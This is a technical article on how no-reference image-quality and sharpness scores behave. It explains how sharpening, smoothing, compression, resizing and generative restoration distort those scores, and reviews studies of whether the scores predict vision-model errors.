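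Thresholds also vary between image collections. Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025), in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology*, discarded tiles from breast-cancer slides as blurred if their variance of the Laplacian was below 500, five times the threshold that Albarillo and Fernandez used for photographs of text. They then blurred 10,000 of the remaining tiles by known amounts and used the median scores to assign each tile to one of several models trained for different levels of blur. Half the tiles at each level score below the median, so a sharp tile of plain tissue can easily go to a model meant for blurred ones.

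### Correcting for content

The simplest correction for contrast is to divide the variance of the Laplacian by the variance of the pixel values. A change in contrast scales both by the same factor, $c^2$, so the ratio stays the same. For the brick wall, it is $240/100 = 2.4$ in sunlight and $60/25 = 2.4$ in flat light. But the ratio still depends on the number of edges in the scene. The sharp plastered wall gets 0.08, which is lower than the 0.11 for the lettering blurred by three pixels. The correction works worst on blank scenes. If an image contains only white noise, the ratio is $20s^2/s^2 = 20$, so a blank scene that was wrongly flagged as blurred before the correction is now rated much sharper than the brick wall.

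Measuring the width of strong edges avoids the effects of contrast and edge count, but the results have been disappointing in practice. *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* (Moles Lopez, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2013) compared 16 features on 48,000 small tiles from 27 slides. Average edge width had an AUC of only 0.79, compared with 0.98 for Tenengrad and 0.99 for the contrast between diagonal neighbours. Some tissue has soft boundaries, and the edge threshold adapts to each tile, so a blurred tile still yields a set of "strong" edges. A feature meant to measure noise reached 0.97 because sharp tiles scored higher on it, which suggests it mostly measured fine tissue detail.

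Edges are a better guide to sharpness if the software can identify the objects they belong to. *Semantic Focusing Allows Fully Automated Single-Layer Slide Scanning of Cervical Cytology Slides* describes a method for smears of loose cells. The method divides the slide into 16 regions, finds cells by their colour, and classifies 200 cells per region as sharp or blurred. The score is the share of sharp cells. Cells of one kind look much alike, so this comes close to holding the scene constant. However, the method can't produce a score if a fault is severe enough to hide the cells.

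Scoring each region separately deals with the dark road, because the lit part gets its own score of 240 instead of being averaged with the rest. Regional scores also show which part of a lens is dirty. The size of the regions matters because, as *Multiplex Imaging Analysis in Pathology* (2024) warns, differences between cells can distort a quality measure at the wrong spatial scale. Averaging the regional scores, as *Automated Quality Evaluation of Cervical Cytopathology Whole Slide Images* (2025) does to get one sharpness score per slide, can hide a small blurred area. Regional scores also can't distinguish a smear on the glass from a background that is out of focus or plain.

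Each camera position can have its own baseline, the usual score for that view, instead of a fixed threshold. A security camera that always faces a plastered wall would then raise an alarm when its score drops from 32 to 8, not whenever it is below 100. In the solar study, subtracting the daily median removed unwanted differences between days, but it would also hide the effect of a telescope that was out of focus all day. To catch such a fault, the baseline has to come from a period when the camera was known to be working. A moving car would need a baseline for each stretch of road, in similar light.

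Two cameras that see the same area offer the most direct comparison. The scene's power $S(f)$ is the same for both, so once the noise is subtracted, it cancels:

$$\frac{|H_1(f)|^2\,S(f)}{|H_2(f)|^2\,S(f)} = \frac{|H_1(f)|^2}{|H_2(f)|^2}$$

If two cameras view the same scene, and one is sharp while the other blurs each edge over three pixels, the ratio of their Laplacian scores is 9 whether the scene contains one edge or ten. Fog lowers both scores alike. The cameras need matching resolution and exposure, because a twofold difference in brightness alone produces a ratio of 4. Nearby objects can also look different from the two positions. The ratio stays at 1 when road spray covers both lenses equally, and a blank wall has no edges to compare.

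### Error rates with real blur

Researchers usually test sharpness measures on ordinary photographs by correlating the scores with people's ratings, which doesn't show how often the measures miss blur or raise false alarms. Hosseini and colleagues report that these correlations are usually low for naturally blurred photographs, partly because the type of blur, the scale and the lighting vary. *BASED* (2023), a benchmark for deblurring software, compared two of the classical measures with people's judgements on two sets of images. The rank correlations were 0.08 and 0.11 for CPBD, which judges blur edge by edge, and 0.62 and 0.64 for the re-blurring measure. CPBD's scores were almost unrelated to people's judgements, and neither measure is good enough to trust on a single picture.

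Moles Lopez and colleagues trained decision trees on combinations of their features, one for the standard pink-and-purple stain and another for antibody stains. They tested the trees on 3,438 new tiles from 97 slides, which an expert had labelled as sharp or blurred. The trees missed 126 blurred tiles (about 8% of them) and flagged 230 sharp ones (about 13% of them). A single tree for all stains missed 211 blurred tiles and flagged 173 sharp ones.

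During training, the single tree did worst on standard-stain tissue with clear structures such as glands. It caught only about 88% of the blurred tiles there, compared with roughly 98% for the specialised tree. Plain tissue with the same stain was hardly affected. This fits the lettering example, since strong structures can keep a score high after fine detail is lost.

The expert had picked roughly equal numbers of sharp and blurred tiles, but blur is rarer in normal use. If 50 tiles in 1,000 were blurred, the two specialised trees would detect about 46 of them and also flag about 122 sharp tiles, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. Moles Lopez and colleagues reduce the number of false alarms by smoothing the map of results, which removes isolated alarms. An operator then checks the areas that remain.

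## How image processing misleads the measures

Software processes the image between the sensor and the model, and most of this processing shifts the image's quality scores. For example, sharpening can lift a blurred image over a threshold, and light smoothing can make a noisy image score as almost clean. By the data-processing inequality, no step that works on a single image can add information about the scene, so a higher score after such a step doesn't mean the camera recorded more. Many steps leave traces in the pixels that a monitor can look for.

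### Sharpening

The usual sharpening filter, the unsharp mask, blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds $k$ times that detail back:

$$I' = I + k\,(I - B * I)$$

Sharpening with strength $k$ uses a blur kernel $B$, which keeps a fraction $B(f)$ of the amplitude at spatial frequency $f$. It multiplies the image's amplitude at that frequency by $g(f) = 1 + k\,(1 - B(f))$. The blur barely changes broad shapes, so $g$ is close to 1 for them. It removes the finest detail, so $g$ is close to $1 + k$ there. The variance of the Laplacian comes mostly from fine detail and depends on squared amplitudes, so sharpening raises it by a factor of up to $(1+k)^2$. At $k = 0.5$, an image that scores 80 can reach $80 \times 1.5^2 = 180$ and pass a threshold of 100.

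Sharpening amplifies the noise as well, because the filter can't separate it from the scene:

$$\frac{g^2\,|H|^2 S}{g^2 N} = \frac{|H|^2 S}{N}$$

If sharpening raises a component's signal power from 100 to 225, it also raises the noise power from 1 to 2.25, so the component still holds 3.33 bits. The noise-equivalent quanta, which Imatest measures, stay the same because they too depend on the ratio of signal to noise. Sharpening can lose information if it pushes pixel values below 0 or above 255, where the file clips them.

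Sharpening leaves a halo along edges. For example, sharpening the blurred edge 50, 50, 80, 110, 140, 140 at $k = 2$, using the light 3×3 average with weights of 4, 2 and 1 as the blur, gives 50, 35, 80, 110, 155, 140, which has a dark rim and a bright rim. In an image 100 pixels wide, this raises the variance of the Laplacian from 18 to 81. The edge still takes three pixels to go from its darkest to its brightest value, so its measured width doesn't change. Some objects, such as road signs with a white border, have real rims, so halos are better evidence of sharpening if they appear around many unrelated objects.

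Sharpening can mislead laboratory tests too. Carfora Ventura, Pacianotto Gouveia and colleagues examined a standard test in *From Video Conferences to DSLRs*, a study for DXOMARK, a company that rates cameras. The test uses a printed chart called Dead Leaves to compute texture acutance, a score that weights the contrast at each spatial frequency by the human eye's sensitivity to it. Adding artificial grain or applying an unsharp mask to a photograph of the chart raised the score sharply. DXOMARK's own alternative is a network trained on people's comparisons of photographs of realistic mannequins. Its scores fell as sharpening increased. A little fine noise raised them, but stronger noise lowered them. DXOMARK has an interest in this comparison, but the weakness of the chart score follows from the arithmetic above.

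### The General Image Quality Equation

Analysts of aerial and satellite images have long worked with sharpened pictures, and their standard formula includes penalties for the side effects. It predicts a rating on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. At level 6, an analyst can tell a sedan from a station wagon. At level 8, the windscreen wipers are visible. One unit is worth a factor of two in resolution. Versions 3 and 4 of the General Image Quality Equation have the form

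$$\mathrm{NIIRS} = c_0 + c_1 \log_{10} \mathrm{GSD} + c_2 \log_{10} \mathrm{RER} + c_3\,\frac{G}{\mathrm{SNR}} + c_4 H$$

GSD is the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels. RER, the relative edge response, is the share of an edge's total rise that happens within one pixel. $G$ is the noise gain, the factor by which processing multiplies the standard deviation of the noise. For white noise, $G$ equals the square root of the sum of the filter's squared weights, which is 2.56 for the filter in the halo example. $H$ is the height of the edge one to three pixels past its centre, with 1 as the true level of the bright side, so a halo can push it above 1. SNR has an unusual definition here: the difference in signal between surfaces that reflect 15% and 7% of the light, divided by the noise.

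Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, give these coefficients for distances in metres:

| Version | $c_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.514 | −3.32 | 3.32 | −1 | −1.48 |
| 4, RER below 0.9 | 5.210 | −3.16 | 2.817 | −0.344 | −0.656 |
| 4, RER of 0.9 or more | 4.955 | −3.32 | 1.559 | −0.344 | −0.656 |

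*Analysis of the general image quality equation* (Thurman and Fienup, 2008) lists them for distances in inches, with 11.81 and 10.251 as the constants. After conversion, the two sets agree except in the noise term of version 4, which the paper prints as −0.334 instead of −0.344. This difference changes the result below by 0.002. As an example of the conversion, the version 3 constant becomes $11.81 - 3.32 \log_{10} 39.37 = 6.514$.

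Valenzuela and Reyes give the values for a simulated sensor before and after strong sharpening. The noise gain rises from 1 to 6, RER from 0.339 to 0.923 and $H$ from 0.786 to 1.003. With pixels one metre apart and an SNR of 30, version 3 gives the following (rounded) values:

| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge response, $3.32 \log_{10} \mathrm{RER}$ | −1.56 | −0.12 | +1.44 |
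| Overshoot, $-1.48H$ | −1.16 | −1.48 | −0.32 |
| Noise, $-G/\mathrm{SNR}$ | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| NIIRS | 3.76 | 4.71 | +0.96 |

The overshoot and noise terms cancel about a third of the apparent gain. The remaining 0.96 is equivalent to nearly doubling the resolution, even though the sharpened image contains no more information. Version 4 predicts a gain of 0.81, from 3.36 to 4.17. A gain is possible because the equation predicts what a person can make out, and sharpening can make faint detail easier to see. Similarly, denoising can raise the V-information of a small network.

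Valenzuela and Reyes conclude that version 4 exaggerates this benefit. Its ratings also jump at an RER of 0.9, where its coefficients change. With pixels two metres apart, an image just below that point gets a rating 0.24 higher than one just above it. Valenzuela and Reyes, who had to compare satellite designs for the Chilean Air Force, say this false peak is popular with vendors. The images used to develop version 4 may also have been sharpened too much. According to Thurman and Fienup, they had an average $H$ of 1.31, whereas a filter that balances blur against noise gives about 1.03 at low noise.

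Version 5, from 2015, drops both $G$ and $H$. It uses the values of the unsharpened image and assumes that the analyst will sharpen it well:

$$\mathrm{NIIRS} = 4.274 - 3.32 \log_{10} \mathrm{GSD} + 3.32\,\big(1 - e^{-1.9/\mathrm{SNR}}\big) \log_{10} \mathrm{RER} - 2\,(\log_{10} \mathrm{RER})^4 - \frac{1.8}{\mathrm{SNR}}$$

In this version, blur lowers the score more when the noise is stronger, which agrees with the theory for lens blur. A fall in RER from 0.54 to 0.339 lowers the score by 0.14 units at an SNR of 25 and by 0.30 units at an SNR of 5. But the equation was fitted to only 49 airborne images, and it requires information about the sensor that a monitor with only the received image doesn't have.

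### Smoothing and correlated noise

Smoothing can reduce the noise estimate far more than it reduces the noise itself. Suppose the software replaces each pixel with the average of a 2×2 block, and the original noise is white with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of four independent values has a variance of $\sigma^2/4$, so the remaining noise has standard deviation $\sigma/2$.

Immerkaer's kernel applies the weights 1, −2, 1 in both directions. Averaging neighbouring pixels first turns these weights into $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1)$. Applying both steps in both directions gives a 4×4 kernel whose 16 weights are all $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$. Its response to the original white noise has variance

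$$16 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 \sigma^2 = \sigma^2$$

compared with $36\sigma^2$ without smoothing. The method still divides by 6, so it reports $\sigma/6$, a third of the noise that remains.

The same calculation gives the results of other methods. The table uses original noise of 6 grey levels.

| | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| True noise | 6 | 3 |
| Immerkaer's estimate | 6 | 1 |
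| Wavelet median rule | 6 | 1.5 |
| Difference between two still frames | 6 | 3 |
| Noise's contribution to the variance of the Laplacian | 720 | 54 |

The frame difference gives the correct noise level, but correcting a sharpness score with it and the $20s^2$ rule would subtract 180 when noise adds only 54. Immerkaer's estimate would subtract only 20. The rule holds only for white noise, and smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. A safer method is to apply the Laplacian to the difference between two still frames and halve the variance. This measures the noise's contribution whatever the correlation between pixels, as long as the noise in the two frames is independent.

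This averaging destroys less information than the drop in scores suggests. It removes stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, but in coarser patterns it weakens signal and noise by the same factor. Rounding then loses some of the weakened detail. The sharp example edge's score drops from 162 to 40.5, so a threshold of 100 would reject an image that has lost little information.

The correlation of noise between neighbouring pixels also reveals the smoothing. Neighbouring 2×2 averages share two of their four pixels, so their noise has a correlation of 0.5, compared with zero for white noise. The sharpening filter in the halo example produces a correlation of −0.17. A monitor can measure the correlation in the difference between two still frames or, less reliably, on a plain surface. Imatest offers a similar measurement, which it labels experimental, for test images. Demosaicing also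 correlates noise, so a monitor should compare the result with the camera's usual value instead of zero.

Many denoisers smooth plain areas but preserve strong edges. The image then gets a low noise estimate and a decent sharpness score, although faint texture may be gone. Carfora Ventura and colleagues decided against correcting the chart score with noise measured on grey patches beside the chart, because denoisers remove so much noise from flat areas that the patches no longer show how much remains in the texture.

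### JPEG block edges

JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from an even grey to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. This rounding permanently discards information, and larger steps discard more.

Compression can raise the sharpness score of a smooth surface. Suppose the brightness of a wall rises by one grey level per pixel from left to right, so the Laplacian is zero everywhere. If strong compression keeps only the average of each block, the brightness becomes a staircase with a step of 8 levels every 8 pixels. The Laplacian is 8 on one side of each step and −8 on the other, so its variance rises from 0 to $2 \times 8^2/8 = 16$. On a textured surface, compression is more likely to lower the score, because it removes the fine patterns first.

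JPEG compression usually lowers noise estimates. It represents each block of an image as a sum of patterns and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. In a plain area, white noise with a standard deviation of three grey levels gives each pattern a random strength with the same standard deviation. At quality 50, the standard brightness table uses steps of 10 to 121, so rounding sets most of these strengths to zero. An image of a plain wall recorded in poor light may then have a noise estimate of almost zero.

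A monitor can detect compression from the grid of block edges by comparing the average brightness difference across every eighth column boundary with the average across the others. The ratio is close to 1 in most uncompressed images and higher after strong compression. Cropping moves the grid and resizing changes its spacing, so the monitor has to search for the grid's position and spacing. Some decoders also smooth the block edges, which hides the grid without restoring the lost detail.

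### Changing the number of pixels

Enlarging an image creates more pixels from the same recording. If software doubles the width and height by inserting averages between neighbouring pixels, the sharp edge 0, 90 becomes 0, 45, 90. The edge now spans two pixels in an image 200 pixels wide, and the variance of the Laplacian falls from 162 to about 20. A fixed threshold would flag the enlarged image as blurred, although it contains everything the original did.

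Shrinking an image has the opposite effect. Averaging blocks of 3×3 pixels can turn the blurred edge 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90 into 10, 80, with 0 and 90 on either side. The sharpness score rises from 18 to about 220, even though the smaller image can't contain more information and usually contains less. A monitor that scores the frame after it is resized for the model may miss blur that was obvious at full size. The threshold has to be set for one image size and one resizing method.

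An enlarged image has little or no power at high spatial frequencies. After doubling the width and height, the original pixels provide no information above 0.25 cycles per pixel, half the usual limit. An out-of-focus lens also removes fine detail, but the sensor then adds noise at all frequencies. A spectrum with no power at high frequencies, not even noise, therefore suggests enlargement or strong smoothing rather than an out-of-focus lens.

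People may also overrate enlarged images. Thurman and Fienup asked observers to match simulated images of an eye chart by how well they could read the letters. Some images were equivalent to enlarged versions of others, so they contained the same information. The observers still preferred the versions with more pixels by 0.1 to 0.3 NIIRS units, which corresponds to a 7% to 23% improvement in resolution.

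### Combining several frames

Phones and other cameras often merge several frames into one, which can add real information. Averaging eight frames of a still scene reduces noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels to $3/\sqrt{8} = 1.06$. The noise's contribution to the sharpness score, the variance of the Laplacian, falls from 180 to 22.5, so the score drops even though the image has improved.

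A moving average can make the frame-difference method underestimate noise. If every output is the mean of the last eight frames, two consecutive outputs share seven of them, so their difference contains only the newest frame and the one that dropped out, both divided by eight. For single-frame noise of 3, the method then gives $3/8 = 0.375$, about a third of the output's true noise of 1.06. Comparing outputs at least eight frames apart solves the problem if the scene stays still. Where something moves, the software may average fewer frames, and the noise then varies across the image for reasons other than brightness.

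Test charts are also less useful for cameras that merge frames or apply learned enhancement. Carfora Ventura and colleagues point out that the standard chart measures assume a linear system and match people's judgements relatively poorly for these cameras. Modern phones also adapt their processing to the scene, especially to faces, so they may process a chart differently from a portrait.

Detail can also come from an older photograph of the same object. *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* (2026) describes a network that restores a poor image using such a reference. It recovered 61 of 80 barcodes and QR codes well enough for software to decode them, while general-purpose methods that also used a reference recovered none. But the result depends on the reference. Given a photograph of the wrong person, two restorers designed for faces produced images that resembled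 that person more than the right one. The new network mostly avoided this, although its restored faces also became less like the right person.

### Restoration that invents detail

How a restoration network fills in lost detail depends on its training. If a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, a network trained to minimise the average pixel error produces a blurry mixture of the two. A generative network produces a sharp image of one or the other, so its output always gets a high sharpness score, even though it shows the wrong digit half the time.

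*Hallucination Score* (2025) measures this for images enlarged fourfold. GPT-4o compared each enlarged image with the degraded input and the original, and rated the invented detail from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). On 276 images, its ratings differed from the average rating from 11 people by about as much as individual people's ratings did. MUSIQ, in the table, is a learned no-reference measure of how good an image looks.

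| Method | Sharpness (Laplacian) | MUSIQ | Rating for invented detail (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR, not generative | 6.6 | 44.4 | 3.38 |
| StableSR, generative | 105.0 | 65.9 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR, generative | 84.0 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| PASD, generative | 82.6 | 65.5 | 2.54 |
| SeeSR, retrained to stay closer to the original | 126.7 | 70.3 | 3.85 |

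Simple interpolation has the worst quality scores but invents the least detail. The retrained SeeSR, however, is sharper than the ordinary version and also invents less. A high sharpness score can therefore accompany either faithful or false detail.

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, reached a similar conclusion with more human raters. They shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height, restored them with six generative methods, and had 200 people rate the 540 results for invented or lost content, with about 20 ratings per image. The rank correlation with these ratings was −0.008 for MUSIQ and no higher than 0.175 for the other four learned no-reference measures. A method that also needs the original, and asks a vision-language model questions about both images, reached 0.618.

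Restoration's effect on recognition depends on the task. In *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025), eight general restorers made text easier to find but harder to read correctly. On mildly degraded photographs, the share of text regions that one text-reading program found rose from 29.5% to as much as 61.9%, but its combined score for finding and reading text fell from 24.3% to between 14.6% and 23.1%. At the strongest degradation, four of the eight restorers improved the combined score slightly, from 12.2% to between 13.3% and 13.9%. At all three degradation levels, a restorer trained together with a text reader did better than no restoration.

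*Learning What to Degrade* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied images for smart glasses. A vision-language model described the original, degraded and restored versions of each image, and other language models scored how well the descriptions of the degraded and restored versions agreed with the description of the original. Three non-generative restorers raised the score by 0.24 to 0.84 points out of 100. Two generative ones, Real-ESRGAN and DiffBIR, lowered it by 5.71 and 2.27 points. These two also had the best results on both full-reference measures, so comparing an image with its original doesn't guarantee a useful quality score. The model also wrote the description of the original, which nobody checked for mistakes.

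*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that restoration made little difference to recognising faces filmed from far away through turbulent air. The share of genuine matches accepted, with false matches held to 0.1%, rose from 62.6% to 63.5%, but the share of searches with the right person among the top 20 results fell from 87.2% to 86.5%. Guo and colleagues point to the restorer's assumptions about faces, such as symmetry, which may be wrong for the person in the picture. Training the restorer and the recogniser together raised the two figures to 64.1% and 87.4%, still only slightly higher than without restoration.

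The strongest evidence for restoration comes from licence plates. In *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing*, Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2026) restored real plates photographed at extreme angles before passing them to plate-reading software. The share of plates read without a mistake rose by 15 to 38 percentage points. Plates have a limited set of characters and a fixed layout, which probably makes it easier to learn what is missing. The non-generative networks did better than the generative ones. The diffusion model sometimes drew a clean but wrong digit where the non-generative networks left a blur that a reader could reject.

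Detail generated by a restoration model fills the high frequencies, so it can erase the trace of enlargement. An operator can still blur and shrink the restored image and compare it with the input. A mismatch shows that the restored image is inconsistent with the recording, but a match is much weaker evidence that the restoration is accurate, because many different images shrink to the same one. If the model starts from random noise, the operator can also run it several times. Any digit that changes between runs is a guess, though a stable digit may just reflect a consistent bias. Measuring quality before restoration and keeping that score with the image is safer.

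### Scores raised on purpose

Anyone who can adjust an image or the software that produces it can also deliberately aim for a higher learned quality score instead of a better picture. *Hallucination Score* describes retraining SeeSR twice, once to reduce pixel error and once to both reduce pixel error and raise MUSIQ. Adding MUSIQ to the goal raised that score from 44.0 to 75.0, above the ordinary SeeSR's 68.7, but worsened the rating for invented detail from 3.65 to 1.61. The peak signal-to-noise ratio fell only slightly, from 25.94 to 25.63 decibels, so a conventional check against the original would have missed most of the damage. The experiment was a test of training settings, not an attack, but it suggests that a score is weak evidence of quality when the supplier of the images has a reason to raise it.

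## How well quality scores predict a model's errors

The effects of blur and noise can cancel out in a sharpness score. General quality scores are meant to cover every kind of damage with one number. Most of them predict how good an image looks to people, so using one in a monitor assumes that a vision model makes more mistakes on images that look worse to people.

### BRISQUE and NIQE

BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator), which Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik published in 2012, starts by comparing each pixel with its surroundings:

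$$\hat I(x,y) = \frac{I(x,y) - \mu(x,y)}{\sigma(x,y) + 1}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of the pixel values in a small window around the point. The 1 prevents division by zero when all the values in the window are equal.

The division removes most of the effect of contrast. If a pixel is 20 grey levels above the local mean and the local standard deviation is 10, its normalised value is 20/(10 + 1), or 1.82. Flat light that halves the contrast changes this to 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67, a drop of 8%. The same change would reduce the variance of the Laplacian by 75%.

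In clean photographs, the normalised values follow much the same distribution whatever the scene. Blur makes the distribution more sharply peaked, and noise brings it closer to a bell curve. BRISQUE captures this by fitting a curve proportional to

$$e^{-(|v|/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $v$ is a normalised value, $\beta$ sets the width and $\alpha$ sets the shape. An $\alpha$ of 2 gives a bell curve, and smaller values give a sharper peak. BRISQUE also fits a lopsided version of the curve to the products of neighbouring values in four directions, because blur makes neighbours more alike. This gives 18 numbers for the full-size image and 18 for a half-size copy. A regression trained on people's ratings of distorted photographs turns the 36 numbers into a score. As *Image quality assessment for determining efficacy and limitations* (2019) points out, a lower BRISQUE score means less distortion.

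NIQE (Natural Image Quality Evaluator) followed a year later. It uses similar numbers but, as *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains, learns from natural images that nobody has rated. It summarises the clean images by the mean $\nu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ of their numbers, does the same for patches of the new image, and computes the distance between the two:

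$$D = \sqrt{(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^T \left(\frac{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu_1 - \nu_2)}$$

Suppose the calculation used one number instead of 36. If clean images have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, and the new image has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.03, the distance is $0.3/\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 2.1.

NIQE measures how unusual an image is, so a perfectly sharp picture of an unusual subject can score badly. In *How Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks in Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Smith, Zuo and colleagues (2024) photographed codes printed on the underside of product packaging, taking ten pictures of each of 14 samples, each further out of focus than the last. The average rank correlation between the score and the amount of defocus was 0.97 for BRISQUE but only 0.17 for NIQE. The variance of the Laplacian ordered every series perfectly, as expected when only the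 focus changes.

Cropping also affected some scores. When Smith and colleagues cropped a clear photograph in steps, the rank correlation between image size and score was 0.97 for NIQE and 0.95 for MUSIQ, although the remaining part was as sharp as before. These correlations show that the scores changed steadily with size, but they don't measure how much the scores changed.

### Scores learned from ratings or captions

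MANIQA and HyperIQA are neural networks trained to predict the average rating that people would give a picture. MANIQA scores each patch, then weights and combines the scores. HyperIQA identifies the content, then adjusts its scoring rule to it, so it can treat a plain sky differently from a blurred face. The accuracy of both depends on how closely new images resemble the rated ones used in training. In the packaging test, the rank correlation with defocus was 0.63 for MANIQA and 0.19 for HyperIQA. Smith and colleagues attribute these results to the difference between packaging and the training photographs.

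CLIP-IQA needs no ratings. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists shows how well the image and phrase match. CLIP-IQA compares the image with the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and calculates

$$Q = \frac{e^{100\,s_{\text{good}}}}{e^{100\,s_{\text{good}}} + e^{100\,s_{\text{bad}}}}$$

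where $s$ is the similarity. If the similarities are 0.22 and 0.21, the score is 0.73. People wrote the captions, so the score still reflects what people call a good photo.

### Four scores and three classifiers

Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested whether such scores predict the mistakes of three classifiers (ResNet34, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B). They used 50,000 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. Besides BRISQUE and CLIP-IQA, they tested total variation and ARNIQA, a network that learns to recognise similar distortions before it is fitted to people's ratings.

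They ran two tests. In the first, they fitted a formula that predicts from the score alone whether the classifier is right about an image, then checked it on held-out images. In the second, they averaged the score and the accuracy over all 50,000 images in each combination and correlated the 75 pairs of averages. The table gives the range across the three classifiers.

| Score | AUC for single images | Rank correlation of the 75 averages |
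|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.48–0.50 | 0.05–0.15 |
| ARNIQA | 0.50–0.52 | 0.01–0.13 |
| BRISQUE | 0.55–0.57 | 0.25–0.43 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.57–0.60 | 0.38–0.43 |

An AUC of 0.60 is of little use for stopping bad inputs. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers at this AUC catches only 18% of the wrong ones. The rank correlations are less certain than the AUCs, with margins of about ±0.2, because they rest on only 75 points.

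### Does independence given the image matter?

Drenkow and Unberath also give a theoretical reason to expect weak results. In their causal diagram, the image $X$ determines the quality score $Q$ and, through the classifier's answer, whether that answer is correct, $M$. Nothing links $Q$ and $M directly, so the two are independent given the image ($Q \perp M \mid X$), and $Q$ has no causal effect on $M$. They conclude that, without further assumptions, ordinary quality scores should not predict performance.

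A quality score can predict a classifier's errors even if the score and the classifier's correctness are independent given the image. Both are fixed functions, so each gives a single result for a given image, and two constants are always statistically independent. But a monitor receives a different image each time, and the image is a common cause of both results. Suppose half the images are clean and score 1, and the other half are badly blurred and score 0. If the classifier is right on 90% of the clean images and 30% of the blurred ones, the score predicts whether the classifier is right with an AUC of 0.81.

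A quality score also doesn't need to affect a model's errors to predict them. A thermometer is a good way to detect a fever, even though warming it by hand doesn't give the patient one.

Drenkow and Unberath partly acknowledge this. They write that a relationship may exist even though their diagram doesn't guarantee one, and they describe the image as a common cause. They propose a score that shares features with the classifier. But if those features are computed from the image, they too are fixed once the image is given, so the independence remains. The argument would also rule out the classifier's highest probability as a predictor of its errors, yet in their tests it predicted them with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85.

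Shared features are still a plausible reason some scores work better than others. A score that responds to fine texture should predict errors better for a classifier that relies on texture than for one that relies on outlines. However, the evidence against ordinary quality scores comes from the experiments, not the diagram.

### A score that uses the class names

Drenkow and Unberath then tested scores that account for the task. One score uses the confidence of a second classifier trained on the same classes. It predicted the first classifier's errors with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.80, but it requires a trained classifier for every new task.

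Their main proposal, ZSCLIP-IQA, avoids this by using CLIP to compare the image with the names of the possible classes instead of the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo." The best version takes the highest similarity as the score, so an image that matches none of the 1,000 names well gets a low score. The AUC for single images was 0.67 to 0.69, and the rank correlation of the 75 averages was 0.74 to 0.82. With the same bell curves as before, an AUC of 0.69 means catching 28% of the wrong answers while flagging 10% of the right ones.

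ZSCLIP-IQA may be better at finding difficult images than damaged ones. In a more realistic test, Drenkow and Unberath corrupted only 1% to 20% of the images and used only the three milder severities. ZSCLIP-IQA had an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for CLIP-IQA, and the result hardly changed with the share of corrupted images. Its scores also seemed to shift less with corruption than those of the other measures. Since the score still predicts errors when nearly all the images are clean, it must depend largely on content, such as a small or half-hidden object.

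Drenkow and Unberath also fitted the prediction separately for each of the 1,000 classes, and all the scores, including the new one, did barely better than chance. Part of the new score's advantage therefore probably comes from separating easy classes from hard ones. That helps predict errors, but an operator couldn't tell from a low score whether the lens needs cleaning.

### Training on the responses of 75 models

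Wang and colleagues, in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, trained a quality score directly on how damage affects vision models. They took 5,000 photographs from ImageNet for classification and 5,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for detecting objects and tracing their outlines. They applied ten distortions to each photograph: reduced contrast, darkness, pixelation, JPEG compression, motion blur, defocus, glass blur, fog, snow and Gaussian noise.

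Software separated the main objects in each photograph from the background, and each part received one of five severities of distortion. This gives 25 combinations for each of the ten distortions, or 250 damaged versions of every photograph. The resulting database, MIQD-2.5M, contains 2.5 million images.

Wang and colleagues then ran 40 classifiers, 20 object detectors and 15 outlining models on the images. Each image has two labels, consistency and accuracy. Consistency is how closely the models' answers match their answers for the undamaged photograph, and accuracy is how closely they match the truth. Both are averaged over the models for the task, with more weight on the better models. For example, with equal weights, if 30 of the 40 classifiers keep their original answer and 28 are right, the consistency is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.70. A composite score combines the two.

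These labels depend little on which models produced them. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the models into groups of 80% and 20%, the composite labels from the two groups had an average rank correlation of 0.91 for classification and 0.96 for the other two tasks. One score could therefore work for many models that do the same task.

The table shows how well several measures predicted the composite label.

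| Measure | Trained on | Classification | Detection | Outlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | people's ratings | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MANIQA | people's ratings | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DISTS, full-reference | human perception | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
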